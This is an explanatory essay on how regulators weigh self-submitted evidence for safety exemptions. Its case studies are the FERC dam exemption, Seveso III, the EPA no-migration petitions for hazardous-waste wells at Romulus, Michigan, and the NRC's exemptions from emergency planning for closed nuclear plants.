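# How regulators assess self-submitted evidence when granting safety-rule exemptions

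## What a safety exemption is and what the applicant must prove

A safety exemption is a regulator's decision that a named company does not have to follow a safety rule that would otherwise apply to it. Agencies grant exemptions under several names, including waivers, special permits and exclusions, in fields such as waste disposal, nuclear power, pathogen research, offshore drilling and aviation. More recently, lawmakers have included similar exemptions in laws and bills on artificial intelligence. The applicant, the company asking for the exemption, usually has to show that the accident the rule is meant to prevent cannot happen in its own case, or is no more likely without the rule. Most of what it submits is self-submitted evidence, meaning tests, models, data and arguments that the applicant produced or paid for.

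### Why rules have exemptions

Safety rules cover whole classes of plants, products and substances, and a class often contains members that do not share the hazard. The EU faced this problem when it revised its law on major chemical accidents and tied the law's scope to a new system for classifying chemicals. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010), the European Commission foresaw that substances would enter or leave that scope automatically, whether or not they could cause a major accident. It therefore proposed ways to add substances to the list and remove them from it.

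The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works from a longer list of reasons. Under *Specific exemptions*, section 53.080 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC will not consider an exemption unless at least one of six "special circumstances" is present. Applying the rule may conflict with another NRC requirement, or may do nothing to serve the rule's purpose. Compliance may cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far more than similar companies have to bear. The exemption may bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety. The applicant may have tried in good faith to comply and need only temporary relief. The sixth circumstance is any other material one that the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule, and an unforeseen reactor design would most naturally fall here. If an applicant relies on the sixth alone, the agency's executive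 director for operations has to consult the commissioners first.

Some of these reasons have little to do with safety. A company may ask the NRC for an exemption because compliance is expensive. But a special circumstance only gets the request considered, and the applicant must still pass a separate test of risk.

### How an application runs

The applicant files a petition that names the rule, explains what the applicant wants to do instead and includes the evidence. Typically, the agency's staff check that the file is complete, study it and send questions, which the applicant answers with further analysis. Much of the record comes from this exchange, so the agency's questions shape the evidence even when the applicant writes all of it.

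Under section 5117 of title 49 of the US Code, *Special permits and exclusions*, a company that wants to depart from the rules for transporting hazardous materials must provide a safety analysis that justifies the special permit. The Secretary of Transportation publishes a notice of the application, and the public can inspect the analysis and comment on it, except for information that other laws protect from disclosure. The Secretary must then decide by a deadline, or publish the reason for the delay and an estimate of the extra time needed. A first permit lasts at most two years. Each renewal generally lasts up to four years and requires a new application with a safety analysis.

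Regulators often attach conditions when they grant an exemption, and may keep the power to revoke it if the facts change. Not every scheme has all of these stages. The American exemption for dams, described below, has conditions and can be revoked, but its regulation doesn't provide for public comment or set an expiry date. An expiry date affects both the applicant's workload and the quality of the evidence, because the holder of an expired exemption must make its case again, taking into account anything learned since. An open-ended exemption is reconsidered only if somebody notices that the case for it has weakened.

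### Burden of proof and standard of proof

An application's success depends on what the applicant must show, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and how sure the regulator must be.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. For exemptions, it nearly always falls on the applicant, and the wording of the law usually makes this clear. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* for dam emergencies oblige every owner to file an emergency plan unless the owner holds a written exemption, so if the evidence for an exemption is evenly balanced, the owner must file the plan. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is looser for certain substances. According to *Guidance on Annex V*, an official guide to those exemptions, companies that benefit from one must give the authorities, on request, information showing that their substances qualify. The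 burden is still on the company, but the company has to meet it only if an official asks, so a weak case may go unexamined for years.

The standard of proof is how confident the regulator must be before it accepts the applicant's claim. Statutes and regulations are vague about this. An American dam owner must "satisfactorily" demonstrate its claim, and a shipper's safety analysis must "justify" the permit, but neither text includes a number. Some regulators use the phrase "reasonable certainty", which means high confidence but not the absence of every conceivable doubt.

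Both of these are separate from the fact the applicant must prove, for instance that nobody lives where the water would go if a dam broke. A law may require an extremely demanding fact, such as the impossibility of any accident, but almost anyone could pass if an official accepts a one-page letter as proof. In principle, a modest claim about risk can also be very hard to establish if the regulator insists on near-certainty.

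### Three kinds of test

The laws differ most in what the applicant must prove, which is usually equivalence, no undue risk, or impossibility.

Under the hazardous-materials statute's equivalence test, the Secretary may grant a special permit if the company's alternative achieves a safety level "at least equal to the safety level required under this chapter". A shipper that wants to use an unapproved kind of container must show that it performs at least as well as an approved one, not that it never leaks. This is often easier than proving that the container never leaks, but it requires knowing how safe the approved container is, which the rule-maker may never have measured. Congress addressed part of this problem by having the Secretary decide instead, where no required safety level exists, whether the permit is consistent with the public interest and the rest of the statute.

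Under the NRC's test, an exemption must be lawful, be consistent with the common defense and security, and "not present an undue risk to the public health and safety". The NRC has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and the regulation does not define "undue". An exemption can make a plant somewhat less safe and still pass. One of the special circumstances in the Code of Federal Regulations covers exemptions that decrease safety, provided that some other safety benefit compensates. Under an equivalence test, an exemption that caused any net decrease in safety would fail.

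Impossibility is the hardest of the three to meet. The EU's law on major chemical accidents, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is usually called Seveso III. Article 4 provides a way to remove a substance from the directive entirely. The European Commission must assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to release matter or energy that could create a major accident, under both normal conditions and abnormal ones "which can reasonably be foreseen". The test therefore excludes purely theoretical possibilities and freak events, but a substance fails it if there is even a small chance of a major accident under the conditions that remain.

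Article 4 also requires the assessment to rest on one or more of three characteristics: the physical form of the substance, its inherent properties (especially those that govern how it would disperse), and, for mixtures, the maximum concentration. The file must include a comprehensive list of the relevant properties, such as boiling point, reactivity and persistence in the environment. It must also describe the conditions in which people store and use the substance, including what might happen to it in a fire.

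Under Article 4, companies cannot petition for an exemption themselves. A member state that thinks a substance is harmless notifies the European Commission and supplies the justification. If the Commission agrees, it proposes legislation to the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission had originally proposed that member states could also exempt individual sites, using harmonised criteria, but the adopted article kept only the EU-wide exemptions for substances. This process is closer to amending the law than to exempting a named company, but it is a useful example because the legislators spelled out what impossibility means.

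The Commission asked the consultancy AMEC, working with the French risk institute INERIS and the research network EU-VRi, to develop a method for applying this wording. The resulting *Guidance on how to consider additional elements* (2014) shows how strict the wording is. It assumes that if a substance can escape from its container, it does. Good tanks, ventilation and fire protection lower the risk but, on AMEC's reading, cannot make an accident impossible, so they do not help the case for exclusion. Storage still matters to the assessment because it determines what the worst accident looks like. Liquid ammonia, for example, may be stored at minus 33 degrees Celsius and ordinary pressure in a tank of more than 5,000 tonnes, or at 20 degrees and nine times that pressure in a tank of less than 800 tonnes, and the ammonia would behave differently in a release from each.

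AMEC also considered whether packing dangerous goods in small containers could justify an exemption. European road transport rules already relax their requirements for such packages, on the ground that the risk is much lower. But a 2002 INERIS report, which AMEC quotes, found from tests that splitting a load into small packages can limit the consequences of an accident but does not eliminate the risk, so the goods could not count as harmless. Goods in small packages can therefore qualify for relief under a rule based on reduced risk but fail a test that requires an accident to be impossible.

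The test is even harder to meet because Article 4 applies across the whole EU. Evidence about one well-run site therefore proves little, and any modelling has to cover the worst conditions anywhere in the Union, as AMEC noted in a companion volume, *Methods for assessing environmental consequences* (2014). AMEC did allow that a substance might conceivably qualify in a particular kind of packaging if EU law made that packaging compulsory everywhere. AMEC's method is advice and does not bind the Commission, but it follows the article's wording closely.

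### The dam with nobody below it

The American rule on dam emergencies contains most of these elements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams and requires their owners to prepare emergency action plans. According to FERC's *Emergency Action Plans* (2015), a plan includes maps of the land that would flood and charts of whom to call, and it commits the owner to seminars, drills, a yearly status report and a full reprint at least every five years.

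Under *Exemptions*, section 12.21 of title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, FERC's Regional Engineer may exempt an owner from this requirement if the owner "satisfactorily demonstrates that no reasonably foreseeable project emergency would endanger life, health, or property". The burden of proof is on the owner, and the standard is "satisfactorily". The owner must prove that danger is impossible, but, as in Seveso III, only in foreseeable emergencies. A single official decides and, because of the word "may", is free to refuse. An exempted owner who needs a radiological response plan, which FERC's special provisions for dams near nuclear plants cover, must still have one.

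The section specifies what the owner must prove but not which documents to send. The natural evidence would be a map of the flood that a failure would cause and a survey showing that nothing of value lies in its path. An owner might instead argue that the dam is so sound that no failure is reasonably foreseeable. The wording does not plainly rule out this argument, but it would fail under AMEC's method for Seveso III, which assumes the release from the start. The difference is considerable because a calculation of the dam's strength is good evidence only if the engineers are right about the dam, while a survey of an empty valley does not depend on their judgment.

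Now suppose that ten years later a builder puts up houses downstream. The original evidence was honest, but the claim is no longer true. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the owner to keep watching for changes upstream and downstream, and to conduct a comprehensive review at least once a year. An owner who learns of a change that might put people in danger must promptly tell the Regional Engineer and start preparing an emergency plan in the meantime. The Regional Engineer may revoke the exemption and set a deadline for the plan.

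For the yearly review, FERC tells exempt owners to inspect the area in person and send a letter by December 31 that reports what they found and, if appropriate, asks for the exemption to continue. Owners must also keep a verified list of people to call if the dam is failing. In FERC's *Annual Letter* (2021), the regional engineer in Atlanta told owners that his office would not respond to future yearly certifications unless it had comments or found them deficient. An owner who hears nothing keeps the exemption. If houses are built below the dam in February and the owner next inspects the area in November, people may live there for most of a year with no plan in place, and for longer if the owner does not look carefully.

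The EU's Seveso III Directive requires authorities to draw up an external emergency plan for each of the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances. They may waive the plan, with reasons, based on the safety report, which the operator writes. According to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), the most common ground for a waiver is that the effects of an accident would stay inside the site boundary or would pose no potential risk to health and the environment. Like the dam owner, authorities have also argued that nothing vulnerable is nearby.

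### Reasonably certain that it is impossible

Some rules require the applicant to show with reasonable certainty that an accident is impossible. Under the American rule on hazardous-waste wells, for example, the operator must show that the waste will not migrate. The two standards are compatible because they apply to different things. The applicant claims that the accident has no chance of happening under the conditions that the rule specifies, and the evidence must make the regulator reasonably certain that this claim is true.

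An application can fail because it claims too little or because its evidence is too weak. Suppose a dam owner has excellent flood maps showing that, if the dam failed in a wet spring, the water would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a farmhouse. The regulator can be very confident in that figure, but rejects the application because the chance is not zero. Suppose another owner claims that no flood could reach any building, but supports this with an old map and a brief visit. This is the right kind of claim, but the regulator rejects the application because the evidence is too weak to give it confidence that the claim is true.

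The owner with the old map might succeed with better evidence, but the owner above the farmhouse would have to change the facts, perhaps by buying the house or lowering the reservoir. Any numbers used should also be separate for each layer. If a regulator is 99 percent sure that an accident is impossible, the remaining one percent is the chance that the claim is mistaken, not the chance of an accident. How dangerous the dam would be if the claim is mistaken is a separate question, and the application may contain no evidence on it.

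### Why the evidence comes from the applicant

Regulators let the applicant, who has the most to gain, supply the proof partly because of cost. Seveso III alone covers about 11,000 sites, and the European Commission found that in 2019–2022 inspectors visited, on average, only 65 percent of the higher-hazard ones at least once a year. They inspected the rest on schedules based on an appraisal of their hazards. In 2022, 21 percent of the existing external emergency plans had not been tested for three years. National authorities mostly blamed the pandemic, but some also mentioned a lack of staff and money. An agency in that position is unlikely to run its own tests for every company that wants an exemption. There is also some fairness in making the company that wants the benefit pay for the proof.

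Differences in expertise support the same conclusion. AMEC expected that candidates for exclusion under Article 4 might be little-known substances that lack the long experimental record of common fuels. The people who make and use such a substance may well know more about its behaviour than anyone in government.

Regulators also depend on the operator for access, because the operator holds the design records and operating data and controls entry to the site. Some of the European authorities that had not tested their emergency plans said they had not received the information they needed. In 2020, when the pandemic kept FERC staff from making all their normal dam inspections, the agency sent many owners questionnaires or relied on them to inspect their own dams. That was an emergency measure, but even in ordinary times exempt owners report on themselves in yearly letters.

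Self-submitted evidence may be accurate, but the applicant chooses the tests and starting assumptions, and the regulator mostly sees the results. The remedy is independent verification, in which someone the applicant neither chooses nor controls checks the evidence. For an exempt dam, this could simply mean having a FERC engineer walk the valley every few years to look for new houses. Without such a visit, the regulator can't tell whether an owner who reports no new houses actually looked.

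## Hazardous-waste wells and the proof that nothing will migrate

Some American companies dispose of liquid hazardous waste by pumping it down wells into porous rock thousands of feet underground. US law forbids them to inject untreated waste unless they can show that nothing hazardous will migrate out of the rock for as long as the waste stays hazardous. For wells, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caps that period at 10,000 years. This is too long to monitor directly, so the operator has to support its claim with measurements of the rock and a computer model.

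### What Congress required

In 1984, Congress lost patience with EPA's slow progress under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste. It banned land disposal of untreated hazardous waste by default and counted injection into wells as land disposal. Under section 3004 of RCRA (42 U.S.C. § 6924), EPA may allow a method of disposal only if it protects human health and the environment. For most wastes, EPA cannot make that finding until an applicant demonstrates, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that no hazardous constituents will migrate out of the disposal site or, for a well, out of the injection zone, the rock meant to contain the waste. This must hold "for as long as the wastes remain hazardous". A company that cannot prove this can treat its waste to EPA's standards instead.

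To keep the industry from benefiting from delay, Congress also made land disposal of a listed waste automatically illegal if EPA failed to act on that waste within 66 months. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), a challenge to EPA's rules for wells, the D.C. Circuit explained that EPA would have to prohibit disposal if it found the evidence on safety evenly balanced, because Congress had already assumed that land disposal was unsafe.

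The statute omits the no-migration wording from one subsection, which covers the injection of solvents, dioxins and certain other wastes into deep wells. That subsection requires EPA to ban the practice if it "may not be protective". EPA applied the no-migration standard there anyway. Industry groups objected, but the judges pointed out that these wastes were no less dangerous than the ones for which Congress had written the stricter test.

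### Two ways to meet the standard

EPA's rules for hazardous-waste wells are in 40 CFR part 148, *Hazardous Waste Injection Restrictions*. An operator can satisfy them by showing that the site's geology and the nature of the waste allow "reliable predictions" that, within 10,000 years, the fluid will not rise out of the injection zone or travel sideways within it to a point where it discharges or meets an underground source of drinking water.

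Alternatively, the operator can show that the waste will become harmless before it gets that far, because it reacts with water or the rock, or becomes fixed in place. This route requires everything the containment route does, plus a description of the chemistry and laboratory experiments that confirm it. The advantage is that scientists can observe a reaction in a laboratory, but not 10,000 years of seepage. However, each waste has its own chemistry, and a commercial disposal plant may accept several hundred kinds. Toxic metals don't decompose, so an operator would have to show that the rock holds them.

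The same standard governs landfills and other disposal sites, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions to allow land disposal of a waste prohibited under subpart C*.

### What the operator has to submit

EPA's rule for wells is far more specific about evidence than FERC's rule on dams, which leaves the owner to work out what to send. The operator must first report the thickness, porosity and permeability of the layers that will hold the waste and of the confining zone above them. It must also report the natural underground pressure, the gradient that drives groundwater flow and the site's chemistry. The layers it relies on must be shown to be free of "known" faults or fractures that could carry fluid, so an undiscovered fault would not defeat the petition.

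Boreholes matter as much as faults because waste can rise through an improperly plugged old well. The operator therefore has to find every well in the surrounding area that reaches the confining or injection zone, determine its condition, and submit a plan to repair any that could leak. It must also test its own wells within the year before it files, using pressure and a radioactive tracer, to show that waste isn't escaping through the casing or cement.

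The operator puts all this information into a model, which must suit the site and agree with the available site data. If the operator uses a value from the scientific literature in place of a missing measurement, that value must be reasonably conservative, meaning that it should make escape look more likely. The operator then does a sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain inputs to see how much each one changes the result, and bases its case on the conservative assumptions this identifies. The resulting bounding analysis uses deliberately unfavourable assumptions and is meant to show that even the worst case is tolerable. A quality assurance plan must cover every part of the work.

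EPA can't see tests that a company chose not to submit, and the rules address this through penalties. Someone at the company must certify, at the risk of fines and imprisonment, that they believe the information is true, accurate and complete. EPA may end an exemption if the operator failed to disclose a relevant fact, and must end it if the operator deliberately withheld one that bore directly on the decision. These penalties deter concealment, but they don't address cases where an honest company investigated too little.

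### What counts as migration

EPA issued the rules for wells in 1988. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and other industry petitioners sued because they thought the rules were too strict, as did the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and other environmental groups, who thought they were too weak. In June 1990 the D.C. Circuit upheld the rules on every point except the disposal of waste in salt formations, mines and caves.

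The industry wanted a test based on harm, arguing that waste seeping a short way into deep rock hurts nobody until it reaches something people use, such as drinking water. The judges answered that Congress had set the limit at the edge of the injection zone. For the same reason, they let EPA count molecular diffusion, the slow spreading of dissolved chemicals through still liquid. One study in the record showed that diffusion could carry hazardous constituents dozens of feet outside the zone. The industry called this distance small, but the judges thought EPA could read the statute as forbidding even a few feet.

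The industry also objected to filing a petition for each well and wanted a general rule that would permit injection wherever a well met EPA's technical standards. EPA had considered letting operators certify compliance themselves but had decided that only a separate inquiry into each site would be reliable. The judges found ample support for that decision and said the studies the industry relied on did not show that operators "could be trusted to decide for themselves".

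NRDC's main argument relied on the difference between a hazardous constituent and a hazardous waste. Any amount of a chemical on an official list, even a single molecule, is a hazardous constituent, but whether a waste containing such chemicals is hazardous depends partly on their concentration. Congress had banned the migration of constituents for "as long as the wastes remain hazardous." EPA read that phrase as referring to the particular waste crossing the boundary, so it allowed constituents to leave the zone if they were too dilute to be hazardous by then. NRDC said EPA had replaced Congress's test with a weaker one.

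The judges called this challenge "quite close" but ruled for EPA. They thought it unclear which wastes Congress meant, and under the *Chevron* doctrine, then in force, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The drafting history also weighed against NRDC's reading. The House bill had no comparable test for these wastes, and the Senate bill's test covered only significant concentrations of certain constituents. On NRDC's reading, the committee that reconciled the two bills had produced something stricter than either without explaining why.

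Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented on this point. She argued that Congress had used a technical term with a settled meaning and that EPA had ignored it. She also pointed out that EPA's reading leaves the word "remain" without meaning. If the phrase refers only to waste leaving the zone, and EPA never allows that waste to be hazardous, then there is no period during which it remains hazardous. Wald's reading fits the statute's words better. In practice, though, a literal test would require an applicant to show that almost no molecules will cross the zone's boundary in thousands of years, and probably no applicant could.

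NRDC also lost its challenge to EPA's definition of the "injection zone," which the waste must not leave. NRDC wanted the zone to include only the porous rock that receives the waste. EPA allowed it to include tighter rock above, so that waste could seep into that rock without legally migrating. The judges accepted this because some seepage is inevitable, and NRDC's definition would have banned deep injection altogether. But EPA's definition is somewhat circular, because an injection zone is any formation, or part of one, that can contain the waste to the required standard. An applicant whose model shows waste rising 200 feet can propose a zone that extends 500 feet up. The applicant's choice is limited because EPA must approve the boundary, and there must still be a separate confining zone above it.

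NRDC won on the question of salt formations, mines and caves. Congress had banned bulk liquid hazardous waste from these places until EPA issued standards for them. EPA replied that its rules for wells might be adequate and that it would decide when someone applied for a permit. The court sent the matter back because EPA had not said which salt formations the rules would suit or explained why. The U.S. Code exempts the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a Department of Energy repository in New Mexico, from the restrictions on salt formations. That exemption does not cover the subsections containing the no-migration standard.

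### The wells at Romulus, Michigan

A recent petition shows how EPA applies the standard. Republic Industrial and Energy Solutions (RIES) runs a commercial disposal plant in Romulus, Michigan, with two injection wells. EPA exempted the wells in 2004, with the exemption to lapse 20 years after injection began. In November 2023 RIES asked for another 20 years. EPA requested more information in April 2025, and the company replied four times between June and August. EPA issued its *Proposed Decision to Reissue an Exemption from the Land Disposal Restrictions* (2025) in September.

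The case for the exemption depends on the order of the rock layers, which EPA described as follows.

| Layer | Depth below ground, in feet | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest source of drinking water | Base at 342 | Must stay free of the waste |
| Rock above the confining zone | 342 to 2,351 | Tight layers that block fluid, and porous ones that relieve pressure |
| Confining zone | 2,351 to 3,356 | Barrier above the injection zone |
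| Arrestment interval | 3,356 to 3,924 | Tight rock in the upper part of the injection zone, where rising waste should stop |
| Injection interval | 3,924 to 4,537 | Porous rock that receives the waste |

RIES simulated the movement of the waste with SWIFT, a program for modelling underground flow. Its estimate of how far the waste would rise assumed that the waste at the bottom of the arrestment interval would stay at full strength for all 10,000 years, although it would actually weaken as it spread. Even with this assumption, the company calculated a rise of only 237 feet, leaving 331 feet of the arrestment interval above the waste. Under the definition of injection zone that NRDC wanted, that rise would have been illegal migration.

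For sideways movement, RIES used a natural flow rate from the scientific literature of less than 0.4 feet a year, or under 4,000 feet in 10,000 years. It did not know which way the water flows, so it modelled flow both along the slope of the rock and across it. It set the edge of the plume where the waste would be a trillion times weaker than at the wellhead. It also ignored any upward loss of waste, so the same waste counted in both the upward and sideways calculations.

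Injection raises pressure much farther away than the waste itself travels. If the pressure rises enough, the salty water already in the rock can climb an open borehole to the drinking water. RIES calculated that this would take an extra 92.58 pounds per square inch, and that injection could produce that much up to 7.11 miles away. It therefore looked for old wells within that distance, although the rules set a minimum of only two miles. It found six that were deep enough to matter, including a plugged injection well drilled by Environmental Disposal Systems. According to the records, all six were soundly built or properly plugged.

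EPA judged the model a valid representation of the site and the search for wells appropriate. It reviewed the geology itself, but did not report in its decision that it had run a competing model or replaced any of the company's values. Apparently nobody checked every figure closely. In one place EPA gave the thickness of the arrestment interval as 581 feet, but the depths it listed give 568. The 13-foot difference probably comes from mixing depths measured from the ground with depths measured from the kelly bushing, a part of the drilling rig that sits above it. EPA also gave a rise of 237 feet both at the end of the 20 years of injection and at the end of the 10,000 years, without explaining why the two should match. The 13-foot error doesn't matter because there are 331 feet to spare, but a reviewer who rebuilt the calculation would probably have caught it.

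### The test hole from 1915

EPA (2025) extended the public comment period on the draft decision after reviewing records of two more boreholes that the company's search had apparently missed. One was a test hole drilled in 1915 about 5.8 miles from the site, and the other was an oil well drilled in 1937 about 7.07 miles away. Both were inside the 7.11-mile radius, and both may have reached the confining zone or the injection zone.

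RIES could not easily get better evidence that the two holes were safely plugged, so it offered instead to inject less, lowering the maximum average rate from 166 gallons a minute to 130. Injecting less reduces the pressure, and in the revised model the danger area shrank to a radius of about 5.69 miles, with the plume reaching another 0.4 miles on the southern side. RIES searched this smaller area and found three wells, each either sound or separated from the injection zone by enough solid rock.

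This is a cheap and sensible fix, but it relies heavily on the model. The 1915 hole lies only about a tenth of a mile outside the new circle, so if the model underestimates the radius by two percent, the hole is back inside. If the revised model keeps the unfavourable assumptions of the earlier one, such as sending all the waste down a single well, the true radius is probably smaller than 5.69 miles. Still, this margin is much smaller than the one between the waste and the confining zone.

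The episode also shows that a sensitivity analysis can miss a forgotten borehole. RIES had varied the permeability and porosity of the rock, the density of the waste and several other inputs, and had reported that none of them made much difference. But varying these inputs could not have revealed the borehole, which someone had to find by searching the archives.

EPA granted the exemption effective December 23, 2025, six days after the extended comment period closed. EPA's *Notice of Final Decision To Reissue the Republic Industrial and Energy Solutions* (2026) sets 17 conditions, many of which turn the model's assumptions into legal limits. RIES may inject only the listed wastes, into only the named layers, at a monthly average of no more than 130 gallons a minute and never more than 225. The conditions also limit the yearly volume, the wellhead pressure and the density of the waste. Without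 these limits, RIES would not have to operate the plant as the model assumes. The exemption ends on January 31, 2043, and to continue after that, RIES must file a complete new demonstration by July 2041.

The Romulus decision is not a one-off. In July 2025 EPA made the same 10,000-year finding for five wells at Vickery, Ohio.

### Can anyone check a 10,000-year prediction?

A critic could fairly say that nobody can check a prediction of where the waste at Romulus will be in the year 12043, so the prediction isn't evidence and EPA is certifying an extrapolation.

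In 1990 the industry complained that EPA's 10,000-year period was far too long, citing congressional reports that described waste decomposing over centuries. The D.C. Circuit recounted that EPA had chosen the figure because it was long enough to ensure that the standard would be met, yet short enough to stay within the limits of what can be predicted. EPA was therefore claiming only that its models hold for 10,000 years. The court found the choice reasonable and noted that an operator whose waste becomes harmless sooner may prove that instead.

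The evidence from testing the models is mixed. In the Romulus decision, EPA relied partly on earlier testing, which showed that the SWIFT code solves its equations correctly. That testing can't establish that the equations describe the rock under Michigan. RIES also adjusted the model to match pressure tests done at the site between 2001 and 2022. In such a test, the operator stops pumping and records how the pressure falls, which shows how easily fluid moves through the rock and whether a fault lies nearby. These are real measurements, but they cover about one five-hundredth of the modeled period, and they provide more information about the porous rock that takes the waste than about slow diffusion through the tight rock above.

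The physics of diffusion favours EPA, because diffusion slows with distance. Waste needs four times as long to travel twice as far. If diffusion accounts for all of the predicted 237-foot rise, the waste would have to spread nearly six times as readily as RIES assumed to cross all 568 feet of the arrestment interval. An error that large is possible, but measurements of rock cores and deliberately unfavourable assumptions make it less likely. The long time span is therefore less of a problem for the calculation than it first appears. The larger danger is that the model leaves out a fault or a borehole that would let fluid bypass the tight rock.

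EPA's remaining safeguard is to keep checking while the wells are in use. Under the final decision, RIES sends EPA a yearly report comparing the latest pressure tests with the values in its petition. The exemption is valid only while the assumptions behind the petition hold. If waste migrates, the Code of Federal Regulations requires EPA to end the exemption, unless the cause was a mechanical failure that the operator can promptly repair or an undetected well that it can promptly plug. But RIES conducts the yearly tests itself, and ending the exemption would stop further injection without removing the waste already underground.

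## Nuclear plants: a spent-fuel calculation and a fire-barrier test

The NRC grants owners of closed nuclear power plants exemptions that let them stop maintaining emergency plans for the surrounding towns. The owners' main evidence is a calculation of how long the used fuel would take to overheat if it lost all its cooling. The calculation covers ten hours, compared with 10,000 years for the prediction EPA relied on to exempt the wells at Romulus, and a physics student could check the arithmetic. The NRC has also judged fire tests of Thermo-Lag, a material that plant owners wrapped around safety cables. Checking those results would require building another specimen and testing it in a furnace.

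Owners make both kinds of request under section 50.12 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets almost the same undue-risk and special-circumstances tests as section 53.080. Section 50.12 doesn't specify what evidence the applicant should send, so the NRC has worked out case by case what it will accept.

### The accident that remains after shutdown

The NRC requires every power reactor to have emergency plans for the site and the area around it. The off-site plans include warning the public, estimating evacuation times and telling residents in advance what to do. The same rules apply to running and closed reactors, so an owner who shuts a plant for good must keep all these plans in place or obtain an exemption.

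Entergy closed Vermont Yankee, a single-reactor plant on the Connecticut River, on December 29, 2014, nine months after requesting its exemption. NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc.; Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (2015) explains that most of the accidents behind the emergency rules start in the reactor or its cooling systems, and that these became impossible once Entergy had removed the fuel. Of the accidents that a plant's design must allow for, only the mishandling of a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) could still release radioactivity beyond the site. Entergy calculated that by 17 days after shutdown, even this accident would not expose anyone at the site boundary to a dose above EPA's threshold for protective action.

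That left a fire in the spent-fuel pool, which is more severe than anything the plant's design has to allow for. Nuclear fuel consists of uranium pellets sealed in tubes of zirconium alloy. Radioactive decay keeps heating it long after the reactor stops, so operators store it under water. If the water drained away and nothing else cooled the fuel, the tubes would heat up, and at about 900 degrees Celsius the zirconium would begin to react rapidly with oxygen. This reaction produces heat, so the fire can sustain itself, and the damaged tubes would release radioactive material. The NRC considers such a fire highly unlikely, but also the only event at a closed plant that might cause a significant release.

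### Ten hours to 900 degrees

The NRC grants these exemptions when the owner shows that the hottest assembly would need at least ten hours to reach 900 degrees. The owner assumes that the water is already gone and that no heat escapes from the assembly, a condition called adiabatic. A real assembly would lose some heat to the air, to cooler fuel nearby and to the pool walls. A partly drained pool can be worse than an empty one, because water left at the bottom stops air from rising through the racks. Assuming no cooling covers both cases.

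With no heat escaping, the calculation needs only one line:

time to 900 °C = heat capacity × temperature rise ÷ heat output

Heating a large assembly containing about half a tonne of uranium oxide by one degree takes roughly 0.2 megajoules, so warming it from 30 to 900 degrees takes 174 megajoules. Spread over ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, that is about 4,800 watts. The assembly therefore passes if it gives off less than about 4.8 kilowatts. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from any plant's application. Vermont Yankee's assemblies were smaller, so each needed less heat to reach 900 degrees and would have had to give off less power to pass.

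At 6 kilowatts, the same assembly would reach 900 degrees in about eight hours, which is too soon to pass. This is unusually easy to fix, because decay heat falls with time and the owner can simply wait. Entergy calculated that the heating would take ten hours at 15.4 months after shutdown. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, NRC's *Evaluation of Exelon Generation Company, LLC's Request for Exemptions* accepted a calculation that relied on 12 months of decay, and the NRC accepted ten months from another owner.

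The formula also shows that if the assembly gives off five percent more heat than the owner thinks, ten hours becomes about nine and a half. An outsider still needs some facts from the company, mainly the hottest assembly's heat output, which depends on how heavily it was used in the reactor and when it was removed. But the NRC can recalculate that figure from the fuel's history, and its staff verified Entergy's analyses and calculations before granting the exemption. A single forgotten borehole could have undermined the otherwise sound model at Romulus, but Entergy's calculation has few places where an unnoticed error could matter that much.

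### What the calculation leaves open

Entergy's calculation is not a pure bounding analysis, because it makes the favourable assumption that the zirconium doesn't oxidise at all below 900 degrees. In fact it oxidises slowly at lower temperatures, which adds some heat and shortens the time. The NRC acknowledged this, weighed it against the conservative assumption that no heat escapes, and judged that the calculation "reasonably represents" what might happen. Entergy made other conservative choices, such as counting the time only from when the pool was empty, although people at the plant would probably respond while the water was still falling.

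The result itself had almost no margin. The exemption took effect on April 15, 2016, within about a week of the date when Entergy's calculated time first reached ten hours. Any allowance for error therefore had to come from the unfavourable assumptions. That allowance is probably large, since assuming that an assembly loses no heat is a drastic simplification, but the NRC's notice describes a judgment without quantifying it.

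The NRC judges that ten hours is enough for the plant's staff to get water back into the pool or, if that fails, for local authorities to protect the public using their general emergency plan. The figure came from earlier exemptions. Entergy had several ways to refill the pool, including electric and diesel fire pumps drawing from the river and a separate engine-driven pump drawing from a basin under a cooling tower. A licence condition required it to keep these arrangements.

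The NRC's own research makes the evacuation half of this argument look weaker. Its 2001 study of closed plants, NUREG-1738, found that nearly all the risk comes from large earthquakes and dropping a heavy fuel cask. According to the NRC, the study also found that relaxing the off-site plans a few months after shutdown adds little risk. The overall risk is low, and formal planning would barely improve an evacuation after the severe earthquakes that account for most of it, presumably because they would damage roads and communications. Formal plans would help more after a cask drop, but the study found that a drop is too unlikely to affect the total risk much.

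If a rehearsed evacuation would go badly after such an earthquake, an improvised one is unlikely to go well in ten hours. The exemption may still be justified, because the formal plans would have done little good either, but the case for it depends mostly on the pumps and the rarity of severe earthquakes, and less on what the authorities could do in ten hours. The heat capacity of uranium can't be used to work out how rare such earthquakes are, so the NRC had to compare the assumptions in NUREG-1738 with conditions at Vermont Yankee. It concluded that the study's risk figures were at least as high as the plant's own.

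Both of the dominant causes in NUREG-1738 are accidents. A deliberate attack could also drain a pool, and regulators cannot estimate the likelihood of one from the frequency of earthquakes. The NRC treated security separately, observing that the exemption did not change the plant's physical protection.

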